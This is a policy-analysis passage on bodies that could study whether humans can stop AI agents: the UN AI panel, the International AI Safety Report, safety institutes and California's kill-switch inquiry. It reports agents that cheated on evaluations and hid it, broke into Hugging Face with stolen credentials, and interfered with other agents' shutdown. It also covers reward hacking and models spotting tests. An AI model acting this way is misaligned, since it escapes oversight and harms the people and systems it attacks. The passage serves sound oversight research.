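Governments could get a review of the evidence on override without a new treaty. Two international groups of scientists, the UN's scientific panel and the team that writes the *International AI Safety Report*, already assess research on AI risks. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and leads the report team. The United Nations University (2025) uses the term "science-policy interfaces" for institutions that synthesise scientific evidence for policymakers. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which both AI groups resemble in some ways.

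### How the climate panel works

Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its 195 member governments agree on the outline of each report, then they and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists elected by the governments then chooses the authors, trying to balance expertise and region. The authors are unpaid. They read published studies and judge what the studies show together, but do no new research for the report.

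Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to consider every comment, and review editors check that they do. The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, cited more than 14,000 studies and received over 78,000 comments.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. Where the IPCC can't estimate a probability, it states its confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. A panel on human override of AI might have medium confidence that operators can halt an AI agent that is still confined to their own machines, because the few known attempts mostly worked. It would have very low confidence that anyone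 could find every copy of an escaped system.

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues explain that government representatives approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line at the end of an assessment. The IPCC's authors can refuse a change that contradicts the full report, so governments mainly influence what the summary emphasises or leaves out. In 2014 they removed several charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, but the charts stayed in the full report. If a study of human override used the same process, governments might remove from its summary a chart of how long each country's data centres took to stop a model.

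Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dismiss a finding later, because its own delegates accepted the wording. But critics have accused the IPCC of being too optimistic about climate impacts for the sake of compromise, and the process takes five to seven years. The UN's AI panel estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to GDN Online. If that continued, it would double at least ten times, a roughly thousandfold increase, while a six-year report was being prepared.

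### The UN's scientific panel

In 2024, UN advisers proposed a group of AI experts modelled on the IPCC. The group would warn governments about emerging risks and identify what research was needed, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). The advisers did not propose an agency with powers like those of the UN's nuclear watchdog.

On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in resolution A/RES/79/325. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

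The panel publishes an annual report and shorter briefs on emerging issues. Both are meant to inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments that first took place in Geneva in July 2026. The next one is due in New York in May 2027, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The panel held its second meeting alongside the Bridgetown summit in November, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reports.

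Staff from the UN's digital office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO support the panel, but it has no laboratory and no power to inspect companies. Its mandate covers only non-military AI, so it could examine whether a bank can halt its AI agents but not whether an officer can recall a swarm of autonomous drones.

António Guterres has described the panel's purpose more ambitiously, saying in Delhi on 20 February 2026 that it aims to "make human control a technical reality", according to The Straits Times' *UN touts panel for ‘human control’ of AI as leaders weigh message*. He had told the Security Council in September 2025 that people must always keep authority over life-and-death decisions, the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. The panel's forty members review research, so they can't make human control a technical reality by themselves,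 but they can tell governments how far off it is.

In its July report, the panel found that reliable methods of control were lacking. It added that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to Rudaw. This is a fairly weak claim, because it would be true whether agents broke instructions one time in ten or one time in a million. An official deciding whether to let agents run a power grid needs to know how often they break instructions.

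### The brief on losing human control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The brief draws on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel released it as an unedited advance version, so the wording may still change.

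The brief sets out the panel's definition of loss of control, which depends on whether people can reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Because the definition requires reliable control, people can count as having lost control of a system even if they later stop it. This arguably happened at OpenAI, where agents were back on the internet within about a day of the company restarting its evaluations. A feasibility study would have to replace "reliably" with a number.

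Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three were present together in a real system that summer. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's distinction between misalignment and ordinary error. A system that lacks knowledge makes mistakes, and improving its competence usually reduces them. A misaligned system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, so improving its planning can make things worse.

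Training can produce such goals through reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task properly, or reward tampering, in which it interferes with the scoring. An agent with the goal of cheating on a test will find more ways to do so as it becomes more capable.

The brief seems to overstate its evidence when it describes the agents as "going to extreme lengths to conceal the evidence" of their cheating. METR found successful disguise in only about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The panel may have had other attempts at concealment in mind, including failed ones. But a review can easily make a finding sound stronger than it was in the original source, and how hard the agents tried to hide their cheating is important evidence about whether people could stop similar agents.

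The main finding is that stopping this activity does not show that humans will keep control of more capable agents. This is clearly right, because even if the episode were a drill, one success is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 95%. OpenAI says the agents also made little effort to thwart human reviewers, so the episode is even weaker evidence that humans could stop agents that did.

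The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and does not predict that one will happen. But in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel refuses to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

The panel does not claim to know whether today's safeguards would work against agents that understood the safeguards and tried to avoid them. Researchers could begin to test this now by running a set of drills, giving the agent a full description of its off switch in half of them and no information about it in the rest. If the switch failed more often when the agent had the description, its reliability would depend partly on the agent not knowing how it worked, and would probably decline as agents became better at working things out.

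### What the brief says about safeguards

According to the brief, the incident exposed simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The panel concludes that developers need to combine several layers of safeguards. More layers should help, but these four failed together, so whether the layers share weaknesses matters at least as much.

The brief reviews approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers and makes no recommendations. Panel member Qinghua Lu, an expert in AI engineering, said that incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards had helped other fields manage dangerous systems, but might not be enough for more autonomous AI. She wants "system-level assurance" that covers both the AI and the system around it. An override drill that included the staff, the network and the model would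 be one way to provide some of that assurance.

The press release is more dramatic, declaring that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It also identifies the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson of the incident. This undercuts the first claim, because if OpenAI neglected the traditional safeguards, its experience is weak evidence that they fail when used properly. The panel makes a better argument when it raises the concern that training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do, since good cybersecurity would not remove those tendencies.

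The panel also notes that AI failures can cross borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This supports collecting records internationally, as the scientists' October letter proposed. It is a weaker reason for running experiments internationally, because one well-equipped laboratory can produce as many failed attempts to stop an AI as it needs.

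### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio has led the *International AI Safety Report* since governments commissioned it at Bletchley Park in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide its secretariat, according to an update to the report (2025). An advisory panel gives technical feedback but does not approve the text. Its members come from 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. People at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have also reviewed drafts.

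Pouget and colleagues report that the chair has full editorial control. When the Irish representative thought the tone of the interim report was "excessively negative", the report included a brief dissent. At the IPCC, governments would have argued over the wording until they agreed.

The first report also relied only on published sources, with no way to use confidential company data. The same restriction would seriously limit a review of override, because companies presumably hold most records of how long it takes to stop an agent.

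The 2026 edition, published in February, defines loss of control more strictly than the UN panel does, requiring that AI systems be operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that people have less chance to intervene before an agent's mistake does harm.

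When asked at the Delhi summit that month what had changed since the previous edition, Bengio pointed to agents that run for long periods, have credentials and internet access, and interact with one another (Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026). Within five months, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials, unauthorized internet access and messages to one another. Bengio's warning was good, but it did not cover how quickly staff would need to react.

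The Safety Report and the UN panel appear to conflict because they use different definitions. In February the Safety Report judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, while in September the UN panel doubted that people can reliably control agents today. Both judgments can be true, because people eventually regained control at OpenAI. Suppose a stop order fails once in 100 attempts, and people recover from nine out of ten failures by other means. The one-in-100 failure rate is relevant to the UN panel's definition, but only the one attempt in 1,000 that ends without recovery would meet the Safety Report's definition. A feasibility study should therefore measure both rates.

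### Speed, independence and political standing

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could produce AI assessments that were quick, independent and politically accepted. They recommended that the UN write broad reports with governments over several years, as the IPCC does, and that independent scientists outside the UN assess advanced AI at least once a year.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) hoped the UN panel could combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy. The UN gave the panel's scientists more independence than Pouget and colleagues had wanted. The panel's findings need no UN approval, which makes it more like UNSCEAR, the UN's committee on the effects of radiation, where governments comment on drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this arrangement would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable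 and less tied to economic and security interests.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | Opportunities and risks of non-military AI | Risks of general-purpose AI |
| Speed | Five to seven years for a full assessment | Annual reports, with a first brief two months after OpenAI's announcement | Annual reports, with shorter updates |
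| Final say on the text | Governments, for the summary | The panel | The chair |
| Governments' role | 195 approve the summary | The General Assembly appoints the members | 30 countries have advisers who give feedback |

The UN panel has so far been much faster than an IPCC-style body could be, but no government has had to agree to any of its brief. Guterres supported the brief on the day it appeared and invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. His support doesn't commit the governments whose companies build the systems. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against the panel's membership. It also declined to back the 2026 Safety Report, although it had backed the first one.

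A critic writing for Tech Policy Press doubted that the UN panel had shown its independence from either industry or governments. States appointed the members from the Secretary-General's shortlist, and the panel must deliver its reports on a diplomatic calendar it does not control. The critic also found it unclear whether governments could filter the findings or whether the panel set its own agenda. The September press release addresses some of these concerns. It says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review the findings, but it does not discuss members' ties to industry.

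Part of the Safety Report's secretariat works for a British government institute that tests AI models, so the report may have to judge that institute's research. Pouget and colleagues wanted a different permanent host for the report. They considered the OECD, the International Science Council and the network of AI safety institutes, but found drawbacks in each.

Bengio's role in both bodies helps them share knowledge, but it also makes any agreement between them weaker evidence. He has warned publicly for years about losing control of AI. If both bodies concluded that people could not reliably stop advanced agents, a sceptic could fairly ask how independently the second had reached that conclusion. A review of whether people can override advanced AI would be more convincing if someone with a different record led it, perhaps an engineer who certifies aircraft or reactors.

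### What a panel can do without experiments

A panel can produce new knowledge by reviewing other people's results. Suppose five laboratories each run 60 drills without a failure. Each laboratory alone can claim only that its failure rate is below about 5%. If they tested the same kind of switch under similar conditions and counted failures in the same way, a panel could combine their 300 drills and lower that limit to about 1%. The panel could also notice that one laboratory never tested a night shift, or that all five used the same model.

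A panel can only combine results from drills that have been run, and nobody has yet published failure rates for halting AI agents. A panel could carefully describe that gap, as the UN panel already has, but it could not fill it because it runs no experiments.

Climate science separates running experiments from assessing their results. Since the 1990s, the World Climate Research Programme has coordinated a project in which modelling centres in many countries run the same simulations and publish the results in a common format. The IPCC then assesses them. A panel on AI could similarly specify a set of drills and leave laboratories to run them, so that it would not have to judge its own experiments.

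A panel would also have to decide which evidence to accept. Much of the evidence on stopping agents comes from company reports and short investigations that no journal has reviewed. Pouget and colleagues note that IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, accepts such material if it considers the material relevant and credible. For confidential data, they suggest trusted intermediaries that could combine and anonymise companies' figures. For example, ten companies might each give an intermediary their times from alarm to confirmed halt, and the panel would see only the range and median.

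### Who could ask for a report on override?

The IPCC's report on 1.5°C of global warming is a useful precedent because the request for it led to new research, even though the IPCC did none itself. Governments at the Paris climate conference invited the IPCC to write the report in December 2015, when few studies had compared the effects of 1.5°C and 2°C of warming. The IPCC accepted in April 2016 and published the report in October 2018. In the meantime, researchers wrote many of the missing studies, partly because they knew the IPCC would need them.

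The UN panel could probably write a brief on human override of AI without a request. Its mandate includes briefs on emerging issues, and nobody at the UN has to approve the findings. A request from the General Assembly would carry more political weight. The Assembly can normally pass one by majority vote, and no country has a veto, so American opposition would not block it. But the panel could not make American companies provide data, and the military exclusion would still apply.

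The Safety Report would be quicker to use. Its team published two short updates between the 2025 and 2026 editions, so Bengio could presumably devote another to human override of AI if the secretariat had the time and money. The British government, which pays for much of that work, would be the obvious one to ask, along with the countries on the advisory panel. Because Britain has signed the Paris Call, it could ask the companies that promised shutdown mechanisms for their test results.

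The wording of the request would matter more than which body received it. If governments asked only whether humans can control AI, they would probably hear again that reliable methods are lacking. They could instead ask how often stop orders fail when agents run on their operator's own machines, when they run on several companies' machines, and after unauthorised copying. If governments also set a deadline about a year away for new studies, laboratories would know which drills to run and when to finish them.

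## National institutes, official inquiries and the network between them

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes since 2023, and the institutes' staff are the people most likely to run the shutdown drills that a scientific panel could assess. They test models for a living, and companies let some of them examine systems before release. The institutes have also run three sets of tests together. California has held an official inquiry into whether the law should require an off switch for frontier models.

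### The institutes' network

Nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

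The new name drops the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from theirs that year. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science behind evaluation. This could help an override study, because governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to time a stop order, though people who worry about losing control of AI might see the change as a retreat. ABC Color reports that the signatories of the Paris Call plan to draw on the network's work for their common evaluation framework.

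### Three joint tests

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tried out joint testing in November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. They ran the model on two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, and documented their methods so that they could compare them. The network concentrated on lessons about method, including how differences in procedure affected the results. Members also had to debug the code together, which suggests that two countries running the same drill may not get the same answer at the first attempt.

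Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, whose results came out in February 2025. It examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Language matters for override because a typed stop order, like a safety rule, has to be understood by the model, whereas a relay that cuts the power works equally well whatever language the operator speaks. If a model obeyed 99% of stop orders in English but only 95% in Kiswahili, orders in Kiswahili would fail five times as often.

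The third exercise, in July 2025, was the first to test agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The AI Security Institute says the aim was to develop common practices for testing agents. The published lists of participants in the second and third exercises do not include the United States.

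None of the three exercises tested whether people could stop or override an agent. The third could have done so with little extra work, because the agents were already carrying out tasks. Testers could have sent a stop order at a random moment in half the runs and measured how long the agent took to stop.

Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff have since run an experiment that the network could repeat. In September 2026 they published tests of whether agents built on 17 models would interfere with another agent's shutdown. Financial Express reports that agents interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Interference was more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents took part. Telling the agents not to interfere reduced interference but did not eliminate it.

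These were controlled simulations, and an agent trying to save another may be unable to reach a well-protected off switch. But the results suggest that testers who examine one agent at a time could badly underestimate how often a stop will fail. Repeating the experiment in several countries with the same open models would show how much of the 38.3% depends on one team's choice of scenarios.

### What the British institute pays for

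The UK AI Security Institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful AI models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. An override study could use the institute's way of measuring safeguards, which is to time how long testers take to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. Testers needed minutes for one generation of models and several hours, about 40 times as long, for a later one. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

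An override study could likewise record how many hours skilled attackers need to disable an off switch. This figure would be useful even if the attackers always succeeded. An increase from two hours to 80 would be a large improvement, although an attack lasting a week could still succeed.

The institute also funds outside researchers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the fund reached about £27 million and the institute announced 60 projects in eight countries.

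Researchers propose their own projects and can receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get free computing. The institute has an advisory board of outside experts that includes Yoshua Bengio. The part of the fund's research agenda most relevant to override is "AI control", which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. For example, a weaker but trusted model might check a stronger one's work and alert a person to anything suspicious. Such research could help people notice when they need to override a model, but someone would still have to test whether they can stop it.

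Grants of this size could pay for many drills. If each drill used £20 of computing, 3,000 drills would use £60,000, leaving £440,000 of a £500,000 grant for staff and a closed network. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, at least for tests on open models.

Some of the companies whose models need testing help pay for the fund. This matters more for a shutdown study than for a mathematical theory of learning, because a high failure rate could embarrass a donor. An override fund could accept companies' money on the condition that they neither choose the projects nor approve the results before publication.

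### The dispute over early access

Even the British institute can lose access to the models it tests. In 2026 the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American officials had judged them secure, NDTV Profit reports. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

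On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed it the next day. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping ministers and technology executives talk. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

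Narayan is right to be cautious. The institute lost access because another government intervened, even though the institute was no less competent and British law had not changed. A company could also withdraw on its own initiative, since the institute depends on developers' cooperation. If several countries relied on one national institute for evidence, they would all share this weakness.

Some override tests need no early access, such as measuring, with an operator's help, how long a model already on sale takes to stop. But testing only models on sale would miss internal evaluations, the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A gap of a few months in testing could also miss a whole generation of models. If the failure rate was 1% before the gap and 9% after it, researchers could not tell whether it had risen steadily or jumped with one new model.

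### California's inquiry

California could eventually require by law the access that Britain must negotiate. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, has not always favoured compulsory off switches. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to be able to turn off the AI models they directly control. He feared that the bill would stifle innovation and thought that the smaller models it exempted could also be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026).

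California Governor Newsom reconsidered after the summer's incidents, and in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, he asked the state's Government Operations Agency to assess the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of several changes to state law. One would require frontier models to have a kill switch and an independent organisation to verify continually that it worked. Others would place independent evaluators inside AI laboratories and make companies report a range of loss-of-control incidents.

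This is the closest thing to an official feasibility study, though Newsom asked whether laws would be feasible, which is a broader question than whether a switch works. A law might fail because the state could not enforce it, even if every switch stopped its model on command. It might also succeed with imperfect switches, if the tests led companies to fix the worst faults.

On 23 September, Newsom named four advisers in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026):

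- Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter product leader and the first White House chief digital officer
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and on legal and technical systems for governing AI
- Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of new technology and once advised the US AI Safety Institute.

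The four advisers are mostly experts in policy and institutions, although they were also to consult technical researchers. It would have been useful to add an engineer who certifies emergency stops for factories or trains. The agency had 59 days from the order to the deadline of 16 November, which was enough time to interview experts but hardly enough to negotiate access to companies' data centres and run a convincing series of drills there.

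### What California recommended

The agency recommended in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* that the state require companies to have verified procedures for shutting down their models, and that officials be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. California Governor Newsom endorsed the recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could use its emergency power if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

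The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan describes the shutdown procedures in more detail. Companies would work with cloud providers to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would periodically test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. These tests would come close to the drills a feasibility study needs. The state would have to set a time limit and a maximum failure rate to make the tests enforceable.

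The agency accepts that models already running on independent servers are difficult to disable. California's plan therefore leaves the same gap as the Paris Call, in which companies promised to shut down only operations within their control. A state could at least measure this gap by asking each developer how many copies of its models run on machines it does not control.

An emergency shutdown order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would remove one delay that worried Colgan and colleagues at Brown University, who expected that officials would have to go to court first. The state's emergency office would investigate after every shutdown order and update its guidance. If it also published when officials issued each order and when engineers confirmed the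 halt, every real emergency would add to the evidence on whether humans can override AI.

Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control, and would have to use the least restrictive measure sufficient to remove the threat. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure protects hospitals and other innocent customers, but choosing the right measure takes time. If officials first suspended one customer's account, the agent might keep running elsewhere for an hour before they found out. A drill could test how often officials choose too weak a measure, which matters as much here as whether the engineers can carry it out.

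Faster reporting might make more difference than the shutdown power. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and the agency wants to reduce this to 48 hours. By 5 July, OpenAI's responders had found that agents had administrator control of an internal service. If that had counted as a critical incident, a 48-hour limit would have required a report by 7 July, four days before the agents took information from Hugging Face's production machines. Under a 15-day limit, the report could have arrived as late as 20 July, after the attack was over. The benefit depends on how the law defines an incident and on whether someone in the state government reads the report and acts on it.

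### Who would check the switches?

California would license the independent verification organisations that test the switches. Evaluators may hesitate to fail a company whose cooperation they need. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reports. The agency suggests that the state could assign evaluations to auditors, so companies would no longer choose who tests them. It could also revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or expertise.

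The agency has until 1 May 2027 to set the criteria for applicants under a law that Newsom signed in September, so licensed organisations are unlikely to run their first shutdown tests before the middle of that year. Developers could volunteer for tests earlier, and the results would help legislators set a realistic time limit.

The new recommendations are not binding. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with it to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the agency's work on independent evaluation. Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, calls the plan much stronger than anything he has seen from another government, and thinks a court challenge is a bigger threat to it than new federal legislation.

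### The federal bill and Britain's refusal

The Kill Switch Act, a stalled federal bill with sponsors from both parties, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems. The Indian Express reports that it would also require frontier developers to build a way to stop their systems quickly. Wiblin notes that new AI safety rules would need enough votes in Congress to overcome a presidential veto, and thinks supporters do not yet have them.

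Critics of compulsory switches worry that hackers could trigger one and shut down systems that banks or power companies depend on. This is a good objection if the switch is badly protected, and a study could help to judge whether the protection is adequate. Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance each year of causing 1,000 units of damage, and a switch would prevent this nine times out of ten. The switch would then prevent an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 18 units of damage a year. If attackers have a 10% chance each year of triggering it and causing 100 units of damage, the expected loss is 10 units and the switch is still worth having. It stops being worth having if that chance rises to 20%, because the expected loss is then 20 units.

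The British government rejected a kill switch for a different reason, which a quotation in the title of Hale's article sums up: "You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". The argument is sound for systems that run abroad, because a British off switch cannot stop a model in Virginia. It is weaker for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and for any model running in a British data centre.

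The argument is about the reach of British law, not whether an off switch would work. It could support an international study, since a country that cannot stop foreign systems has a particular interest in knowing whether their operators can. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" in drawing up a single set of global standards for frontier AI, according to LBC. He plans to make this the main focus of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of leading economies. A standard for timing shutdowns would fit that plan without requiring Britain to adopt a switch alone.

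### What an international programme could copy

The institutes could begin with a drill that they all run in the same way. The network's pilot is a useful precedent, because its members compared methods and tried two testing platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, before drawing conclusions. If an agent kept running after a stop order on one platform but not on the other, the fault might lie in the testing software. Researchers would want to rule this out before telling a government that the model could not be stopped.

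Repeating the drill in several countries would also guard against a single team's mistakes, provided each team ran it often enough. Suppose one institute records three failures in 300 drills and another records nine in 300. If their true failure rates were identical, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time. If each ran 3,000 drills and they recorded 30 and 90 failures, chance would very rarely produce so large a gap. The institutes could then look for a difference in the staff, the software or the wording of the order.

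Governments could pay for this through a common fund like the Alignment Project. That project lets researchers propose their own ideas, which is a good way to find new mechanisms but leaves nobody responsible for repeating dull experiments. An override fund could instead reserve a third of its money for repeating drills, or £9 million of a £27 million budget, and let researchers compete for the rest.

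Access to closed models needs a written agreement so that it doesn't depend on the goodwill of one minister or company. Developers could promise a fixed period of testing for every major model, and governments could promise not to interrupt it without notice and a stated reason. The United States could still break such a promise, so the institutes should always run the same drill on an open model too. Tests on open models would keep the series going if access to closed ones stopped, though they might not reveal whatever made the newest closed model harder to halt.

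California might be able to help even if the federal government would not. Under the state's proposed rules, verification organisations would give state regulators their full findings, and the state could share average failure rates with institutes abroad. American states cannot make treaties, but California has linked its carbon permit market with Quebec's since 2014, and the first Trump administration lost a lawsuit against the arrangement in 2020. An agreement to exchange drill results should be easier to defend in court because it would involve neither money nor a common market. The federal government might still try to block it on national security grounds.
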